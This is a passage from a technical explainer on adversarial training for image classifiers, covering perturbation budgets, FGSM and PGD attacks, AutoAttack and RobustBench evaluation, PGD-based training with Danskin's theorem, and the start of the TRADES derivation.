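# Adversarial training with PGD, TRADES and MART: how objectives, schedules and perturbation budgets determine robustness

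## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and the measurement of robustness

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to be harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image to push the current network towards a mistake, within a fixed limit on how far any pixel value may move, and the network then learns the correct label for the altered image. The method addresses a weakness that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013. They found that neural networks with excellent test scores misclassify adversarial examples, which are images that differ from correctly classified ones by amounts a person would not notice. Comparing training methods requires measuring how robust each network is, and it is easy to get that measurement wrong.

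Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If it correctly assigns an image x to class c, then another image z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier assigns z to a different class, the distance between x and z is at most ε (the perturbation budget), and z is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

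Most work on adversarial training measures the distance between two images with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel value. The set of permitted images around x is called the ℓ∞ ball, although it is shaped like a box, because each value may change by up to ε independently of the others. Changing every value by ε therefore gives the same distance as changing only one by ε. Other norms measure distance differently. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ℓ0 counts the values changed. A network that resists perturbations limited under one norm may be much weaker against those limited under another.

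### Budgets in brightness steps

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 rescales it to between 0 and 1, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A budget of 8/255 (0.0314) therefore lets each value move up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 250 anywhere from 242 to 255, the maximum. A budget of 4/255 (0.0157) allows up to four steps.

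Papers write the same budget in different ways. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) counts in brightness steps and uses ε = 8 for colour images. Other papers write 0.031, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives as 8/256. On the usual scale, 0.031 is about 7.9/255, and the missing tenth of a step matters only when comparing networks with nearly equal robustness. Preprocessing causes more confusion because it can change the scale on which ε is measured. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.007, which was the size of a single brightness step after the network converted the image to real numbers.

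Robustness measurements also lose their meaning when the perturbation budget is too large. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, and point out that an adversary allowed to change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The images come mostly from three collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. A fourth collection, MNIST, contains handwritten digits. Its usual perturbation budget is 0.3, which looks large but is workable because the images are nearly binary. The networks are mostly residual networks, in which shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. ResNet-18 has 18 layers,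 and PreActResNet-18 reorders the operations inside its blocks. A WideResNet has more channels per layer. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and is ten times the basic width.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and why the second is an estimate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the ideal sense, is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Testing every perturbation is infeasible. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and even if each could change only in steps of 1/255, up to 8/255 in either direction, there would be 17^3,072 possible perturbations, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network.

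Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack, which searches for adversarial examples, and counting the images that survive it. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, while a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but that bound is often far too low unless the network was trained to improve it. One small CIFAR-10 network trained that way has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under a strong attack. The two bounds are only 0.4 percentage points apart, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

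### FGSM and PGD

Most attacks need a measure of how wrong the network is, and the standard one is cross-entropy. Write z_j for the network's raw score (its logit) for class j and p_y for the probability that it gives to the correct class y. Then

CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The loss is about 0.1 when p_y = 0.9 and 2.3 when p_y = 0.1. Training changes the network's weights θ to lower this loss, while an attack changes the image to raise it, with the weights fixed.

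The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss L. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the success of this crude step to the nearly linear behavior of networks. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts its output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays tiny. For a CIFAR image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude. The linear explanation is exact for logistic regression, where FGSM is the strongest possible attack within the budget. On MNIST threes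 and sevens at ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

On a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so several small steps do better than one big one. Kurakin and colleagues took such steps and clipped the result to the budget, a refinement that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, repeats

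x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, the operation that returns a point to the nearest permitted one. For the ℓ∞ ball the projection is plain clipping. Suppose a value began at 100 with a budget of eight steps and now stands at 107. A move of two would take it to 109, and the projection puts it back to 108. Values also have to stay within the legal range from 0 to 1. The attack usually begins from a random start, a point chosen at random inside the ball, so that it does not always climb the same slope.

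Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At ε = 8, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps of size 2, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. The network was the same in each test, so the ten-point gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD comes from the attack. When the attacker had no access to the network and generated the seven-step examples on an ordinarily trained copy instead, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the figure for clean images.

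They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it reached similar losses each time. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for their own network, whose released version scores 44.04% on the much heavier test described below, but it has failed badly for many other networks.

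### How a PGD test overstates robustness

Croce and Hein trace the failures to two choices. One is the fixed step size. The loss tends to level off after a few iterations whatever the step, so a large iteration count says little about an attack's strength. The other, and the more damaging, is cross-entropy itself. Its gradient is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)·∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i·∇ₓz_i,

and if the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and both terms disappear. Take three classes with logits 10, 8 and 4, the first being correct. The network's confidence is about 88% and the gradient is usable. Now multiply all logits by 100. The network makes exactly the same decisions as before, so it is exactly as easy to fool, but the runner-up's probability is now around e^(−200), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is zero, its sign is zero, and PGD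 stands still.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network lacks useful gradients for finding adversarial examples even though they exist. Athalye and colleagues studied defences that cause it by design and identified three causes. Gradients may be missing or wrong because the defence includes a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. They may be random because the defence randomizes the input or the network. They may also vanish or explode because the defence runs a long loop of computation before producing an output. Of nine defences presented at ICLR 2018 as robust to an attacker with full access, seven relied on such effects. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

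Zero gradients can also arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in ordinary small networks trained to read marks on ballots, because the networks were so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that give masking away:

- FGSM or another single-step attack beats an iterative one, which should be strictly stronger.
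- A black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs or works through a substitute network, beats a white-box attack with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling inside the ball (100,000 points or more) turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget does not bring the attack more success.

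Any of these signs is good reason to distrust a result, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the result is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected to the later habit of treating their absence as proof of robustness.

### AutoAttack

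Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack (AA), a fixed test with no settings for the tester to tune. It runs four attacks and counts a network as robust on an image only if all four fail.

Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, and at set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. After each halving it resumes from the best point it has found. One version maximizes cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

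DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits 10, 8 and 4 this is −2/6. Multiply the logits by 100 and it is still −2/6, so overconfidence no longer hides anything. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, also towards nine target classes. These three run for 100 iterations each time. Square Attack uses no gradients at all: it tries random changes, keeps those that help, and may query the network 5,000 times.

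The reason for using four attacks is clearest on networks where some of them fail. The figures below compare Mądry and colleagues' network with four defences from 2019 and 2020: neural level sets, adversarial interpolation, k-winners-take-all (which silences all but the strongest units in a layer) and Pang and colleagues' replacement for the usual training loss. They are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, taken from Croce and Hein, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031 for level sets and k-winners-take-all.

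| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
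| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the gradient attacks all agree to within a point. In the last row, a tester who used only cross-entropy would have reported the network as the most robust in the world, although it has no robustness. On k-winners-take-all, FAB is ineffective and the black-box attack does best, which is the second warning sign listed above.

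On average across 43 networks, the choice of loss function affected robust accuracy more than APGD's adaptive step size did. Ordinary PGD in its best setting reduced robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR, while APGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. For plain adversarial training the difference is usually modest, about three points for Mądry and colleagues' network.

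### RobustBench

AutoAttack is also the standard test of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up. The leaderboard fixes the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 on ImageNet. It accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimization loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules tend to hamper the attack without making the network much more robust, and no standard test evaluates them reliably. A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so that the maintainers can run the test themselves.

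The "standard accuracy" column gives accuracy on clean inputs, but does not show how much accuracy was lost to robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points. "AutoAttack robust accuracy" is the standard test result, and "best known robust accuracy" is the lowest figure from any evaluation, so "best" means best for the attacker. Entries are ranked by this last column. One entry with 75.28% under AutoAttack ranks below another with 73.71% because an attack adapted to the first entry's design reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

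A further column flags a result as potentially unreliable when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Its reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. The "Extra data" column marks the use of training images from outside the dataset. Synthetic images do not count, so an entry trained on 300 million of them has a cross in that column and a note under its title. The last two columns give architecture and venue.

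Croce and colleagues warn that a high rank does not guarantee safety in deployment. A robust classifier must resist small ℓ∞ changes, but resisting them is far from enough to make it robust.

### Three different things called weak

People call a network "weakly robust" for reasons that have little to do with each other.

A network that performs poorly at 8/255 may have been trained for a smaller budget, such as 4/255, and be robust at that budget. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better at budgets below the training one, while accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply soon after the training budget of 0.3. JEM-10, a classifier also trained to model the images themselves, has 47.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 but only 9.92% at 8/255. Quoted without its budget, the first figure looks better than Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% at 8/255.

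Poor training can also cause low robust accuracy, even when the budget is the intended one and the test is strong. On RobustBench, two WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra data but by different methods have robust accuracies of 41.47% and 58.04% at 8/255. Training can even collapse altogether. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in which single-step training from a random start reached 43.17% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 0.00% at 12/255. Another low-compute method reached 28.04% at 12/255, so some robustness was achievable at that budget.

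A weak test can also make a network appear robust when it isn't. None of the robustness reported for Pang and colleagues' network in the table was real. Adversarial interpolation had some real robustness, but its reported 68.7% fell to an ordinary 36.45%. Such overestimates can also arise by chance. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that when networks were trained on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, a widely used training objective, using identical settings but different random seeds, some scored far higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. A tester who ran only PGD would have picked those networks as the best.

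No fixed robust accuracy separates weakly from strongly robust networks. About 44% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was among the best results in 2018 but is now near the bottom of the serious entries, and the same figure would mean something different on CIFAR-100. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness is a curve over all budgets and that the curves of different networks cross, so the order of two networks can depend on the budget. In its ℓ∞ comparison of ten ImageNet networks, every network moved at least two places in the ranking when ε was changed from the RobustBench value. The paper adds that AutoAttack cannot determine how close it came to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong network or an attack that missed something. Robust accuracy therefore needs to be reported with the dataset, budget and attack, and networks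 can be called "weakly" or "strongly" robust only relative to others evaluated with the same three.

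## Training on PGD examples

PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) trains a network on images generated by the PGD attack, which is also used to test finished networks. Mądry and colleagues developed the method in 2017, and it is the baseline for later objectives, including TRADES and MART.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training images small. PGD-AT replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

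min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, L is the cross-entropy, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximization attacks the network with its weights fixed, and the outer minimization trains those weights. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, each attack is computed against the network's current weights. Adversarial examples computed once, against an earlier version of the network, therefore can't replace new ones computed against the current version.

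Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. Two groups applied the idea to neural networks before 2017, but they used only single-step attacks and considered the inner problem hard to solve. Mądry and colleagues argued that several gradient steps solve it well enough.

The objective is attractive because a low enough worst-case loss on an image guarantees that no attack within the perturbation budget can succeed. If that loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every permitted perturbation. In practice, PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low loss on PGD examples is reliable evidence of robustness only if PGD comes close to that maximum.

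Cross-entropy is also an imperfect proxy for classification error. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with 40% probability and two wrong classes with 30% each, while another leaves the correct class with 45% and gives a single wrong class 55%. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second makes the network misclassify the input. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that zero-sum methods, in which the attacker and network compete over the same loss, have not produced enough robustness, and that the two should have different objectives.

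### The training loop

One update of PGD-AT goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. Give each image a random start inside the ball around it.
3. With the weights fixed, run K steps of PGD on each image, each one a signed move of size α followed by a projection.
4. Compute the loss on the final images with the original labels, and use its gradient with respect to the weights for one ordinary training step.
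5. Discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 iterations, with ε = 8 and α = 2 in brightness steps. A pixel value that starts at its original level can reach the edge of its allowed range in four iterations. Seven iterations can move a value by at most 14 brightness steps, so one that starts at one edge can cross most of the 16-step range but not all of it. The attack runs only once each time an image comes up, without restarts, because the image gets a new random start the next time.

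PGD-AT computes its loss only on PGD examples, whereas the earlier recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on clean images and their FGSM versions. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, their recipe cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained networks on images with random noise of the same size added, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise. Random noise rarely raises the loss much, so the network learns little from it.

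### Why the gradient at the worst point can be used

The training step needs the gradient of ρ, which contains a maximum. Changing the weights alters the loss at the current worst perturbation and may also change which perturbation is worst. Step 4 ignores this second effect and treats the altered image as a fixed training image.

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. For a single image, write g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) and φ(θ) = max_{δ∈S} g(θ, δ). Suppose that S is compact (closed and bounded, for the ℓ∞ ball), that g is differentiable in θ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

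∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

The movement of δ* does not affect the gradient of φ because the loss is flat around a maximum in any direction in which δ* could shift. A small shift therefore changes the loss much less than the new weights do directly. If several perturbations tie for the maximum, φ may have no gradient, but it still has a slope in each direction h, equal to the largest value of h·∇_θ g(θ, δ) among the tied perturbations.

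Real networks break these conditions in several ways. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because the kinks have measure zero, so training should practically never hit them. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows for kinks but still requires a perturbation that attains the maximum.

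PGD may stop at a local maximum, so it isn't guaranteed to find the perturbation that maximizes the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that Danskin's theorem still applies within a smaller region around the local maximum, where that point is the highest. The update then improves the network against an adversary restricted to that region, though the objective requires robustness across the whole ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes a worse case, in which a suboptimal perturbation gives a gradient of zero and training stops. This could happen on an image where PGD gets stuck at a point that the network classifies correctly with near certainty. The network then learns almost nothing from the image, even if a damaging perturbation exists elsewhere in the ball.

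When two perturbations are equally bad, a training step can raise the worst-case loss even if the attack is perfect, whatever the learning rate. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproving Mądry and colleagues' claim that stepping against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Suppose a network has two weights and an image has two equally bad perturbations, whose gradients are (1, 1) and (−2, 1). Stepping against the first gradient moves the weights in the direction (−1, −1). Per unit of a small step, the loss falls by 2 at the first perturbation but rises by 1 at the second, so the worst-case loss rises. The direction (0, −1) would have lowered the loss at both. Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded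 that it must fall in the opposite direction, but when perturbations tie, it can rise in both directions.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update, Danskin's Descent Direction. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than PGD in the early stages of training and was more stable. However, PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using batch statistics. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

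So the theorem motivates PGD-AT without proving that it works. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the method gives good robustness in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. As evidence, Mądry and colleagues reported that the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily. This is limited evidence because the same attack generates the examples and measures the loss, and a network can learn to resist one attack while remaining vulnerable to others. Results under attacks not used in training are better evidence.

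### A linear classifier, where the maximum is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. Let the label y be −1 or 1 and the score be w·x + b. The margin is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The FGSM perturbation is δ = −ε·y·sign(w), so each weight costs the margin ε|w_i|, and the total loss of margin is

ε·Σ_i |w_i| = ε‖w‖₁.

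If all 3,072 weights for a CIFAR image have absolute value 0.01, those values sum to 30.72, so a worst-case perturbation lowers the margin by 0.96 at 8/255 and by 0.48 at 4/255 (ignoring pixels too close to black or white to move the full distance). An image with a margin of 0.7 is therefore still classified correctly at 4/255 but misclassified at 8/255. Changing every value by +8/255 or −8/255 at random would typically shift the margin by only about 0.017, because the changes would mostly cancel out.

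The usual loss for such a classifier is log(1 + exp(−m)). Adversarial training replaces it with

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

For an image with a clean margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 without an attack, 0.47 at 4/255 and 0.68 at 8/255. Training can reduce this loss by raising the margin or shrinking the weights. The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the adversarial penalty is inside the loss and fades once the margin is large enough, whereas weight decay applies regardless of the margin. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but with a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer, training error stayed above 5%.

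The formula also determines which pixels the classifier can use. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that a pixel keeps a non-zero weight only if, after allowing for the other pixels, its average value differs between the two classes by more than 2ε. These averages give more weight to images that are harder for the classifier. At ε = 8/255 the required difference is 16 brightness steps, because an attacker can brighten the pixel by eight steps in one class and darken it by eight in the other. A robust linear classifier cannot use smaller differences, even though they may help on clean images.

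In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) modelled adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and classifier take turns giving their best response to the other's last move. They proved that the game may never settle, even for a linear classifier, although it has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. PGD-AT changes the weights less after each attack than a full best response would, but the result shows that alternating play can fail to find a good solution even when one exists.

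### What the restarts revealed

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and reached similar losses. This is important evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well, because there is no exact formula for the worst perturbation of a deep network's input. The final losses were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball around an image therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with similar loss, which explains why a single run per image is usually enough for training. It also means that near-ties, the situation behind Latorre and colleagues' objection, are common. New random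 starts in each epoch may reduce this problem by exposing the network to different maxima.

Similar results from repeated runs do not prove that the runs found the true maximum. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Croce and Hein reached higher losses with Auto-PGD than with 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum at any of seven step sizes.

### Capacity and the failure of FGSM training

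The lowest achievable loss in the min-max problem depends on the network, and if it is high, even a perfect solution is of little use. A simple boundary may be enough to separate two sets of points, but a boundary that also avoids the box around each point usually has to be more complicated.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a very small network and repeatedly doubling its size. The first network had layers of two filters, four filters and 64 units. The smallest networks learned to classify clean images, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every image the same class. This solution is poor but stable, because a network that assigns each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 on every image, and no attack can raise it. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell.

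*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compared a simple residual network with one ten times as wide on CIFAR-10, training each on clean images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. The table gives accuracies in percent, with all attacks at a budget of 8/255.

| Network and training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, clean | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
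| Simple, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, clean | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

With PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of accuracy under PGD-20. With ordinary training, it added 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Width therefore helped mainly by reducing the clean accuracy lost in switching from ordinary to PGD training, from 13.3 points for the simple network to 7.9 for the wide one.

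The wide network trained on FGSM examples at this budget classified 95.1% of FGSM examples and 90.3% of clean images correctly, but PGD fooled it on every test image. FGSM examples can be easier to classify than clean images because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. This effect is known as label leaking. FGSM also produces only a narrow set of examples, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to anything else. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear within the ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on. Later work made single-step training viable at 8/255 by adding a random start.

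The researchers inspected the small MNIST network they had trained on PGD examples. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. In effect, the layer made three copies of the image and set every pixel below a threshold to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. The researchers then built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image, so thresholding was evidently only part of what the original network had learned.

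### The original network under stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues also invited others to attack their method. For *cifar10 challenge* (2017), they trained a wide network with the same budget of 8/255, published the code and kept the weights secret until December 2017. This network comes from a different training run than the one in their paper, so its results differ slightly. The AutoAttack figure below comes from Croce and Hein, and a dash means there is no published figure.

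| Attack | Network in the paper | Released network |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3 | 87.14 |
| FGSM | 56.1 | 55.55 |
| PGD-20 | 45.8 | 47.04 |
| PGD-20 with 10 restarts | – | 45.21 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | – | 44.71 |
| AutoAttack | – | 44.04 |

The paper's 45.8% and AutoAttack's 44.04% are not directly comparable because they come from different networks. On the released network alone, ten restarts account for 1.8 points of the three-point drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack. This is compatible with the narrow range of losses in the restart experiment, because a tiny difference in loss can decide whether an attack succeeds on an image near the decision boundary, and a test with ten restarts counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

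Keeping the weights secret affected accuracy much more than the choice among these stronger attacks. The best of the contest's initial black-box attacks, which used a public network trained in the same way, reduced accuracy to 63.39%. The comparable attack with full access reduced it to 47.04%.

Most of the reported robustness held up, but an attacker could still fool the released network on more than half of the test images. The same objective later reached 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack with a larger network and early stopping, according to RobustBench.

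### The cost per batch

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. PGD-AT needs K such pairs of passes for the attack and one more for the weight update, which makes eight pairs when K = 7. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make 391 batches of 128, so one epoch (one pass through the training set) takes 3,128 pairs instead of 391. On MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01, each batch needs 41 pairs.

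*Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the slowdown from K attack steps as a factor of K, which leaves out the update pass. Including it gives K + 1, but the factor can be somewhat lower because an attack pass needs gradients only for the image and can skip those for the weights. If the forward pass, the gradients passed back through the layers and the gradients for the weights each take about the same time, an attack pass takes two thirds as long as a training pass. Seven-step training then takes roughly 5.7 times as long as ordinary training.

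Free adversarial training saves more computation by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats each batch K times to build up the perturbation, training the network on every repetition. The perturbation is always slightly out of date because the weights change at the same time. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses this variant to train its robust networks, with the same min-max objective. On RobustBench, the original free-trained network has 41.47% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network with the same listed architecture.

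## TRADES and the separation of clean error from boundary error

PGD-AT computes its loss on attacked images alone, so it has no setting that controls how much clean accuracy a network gives up for robustness. TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) adds one, a coefficient called β. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived TRADES by splitting a network's errors under attack into those on images that it misclassifies even without an attack and those on images that it classifies correctly until an attacker perturbs them. The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error, and β sets the balance between them.

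### Splitting the robust error

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = 1. It computes a score f(x) and picks the class that matches the score's sign, so it is right when f(x)·y > 0. Three error rates describe it:

- The clean error R_nat (Zhang and colleagues call it natural error) is the probability that f(x)·y ≤ 0.
- The robust error R_rob is the probability that some x′ within ε of x has f(x′)·y ≤ 0.
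- The boundary error R_bdy is the probability that the classifier is right about x but some x′ within ε of x has f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0, which puts x within ε of the decision boundary.

These satisfy

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

An image that the classifier gets wrong counts towards the robust error, because leaving an image unchanged is one of the permitted perturbations. If the classifier gets an image right, the score f(x) has the same sign as y, so a perturbation makes f(x′)·y ≤ 0 exactly when it makes f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. The image therefore counts towards the robust error exactly when it counts towards the boundary error. Every image falls into exactly one of these two cases, so the robust error is the sum of the clean error and the boundary error.

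Robust error can be split into clean error and boundary error for any number of classes, with boundary error equal to clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' released network has a robust error of 55.96% under AutoAttack, made up of 12.86 points of clean error and 43.10 points of boundary error. More than three quarters of its errors under attack are therefore on images that it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

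Reducing clean error can increase boundary error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which they cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100%, because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that gives every point the same label has no boundary error, and its clean and robust errors are both 50%. The example is extreme because points with opposite labels lie closer together than the perturbation budget, and real images may not force the same trade-off.

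### The upper bound

Counting errors gives a function that jumps between 0 and 1 on each example, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Zhang and colleagues replace the count with a surrogate loss φ that falls as the margin m = f(x)·y grows. They require φ to be classification-calibrated, which means that wherever one label is more likely than the other, any score favouring the less likely label must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best available score. The hinge loss max(1 − m, 0) and the logistic loss log₂(1 + exp(−m)) both qualify.

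Their upper-bound theorem is

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + E[ max_{x′} φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ].

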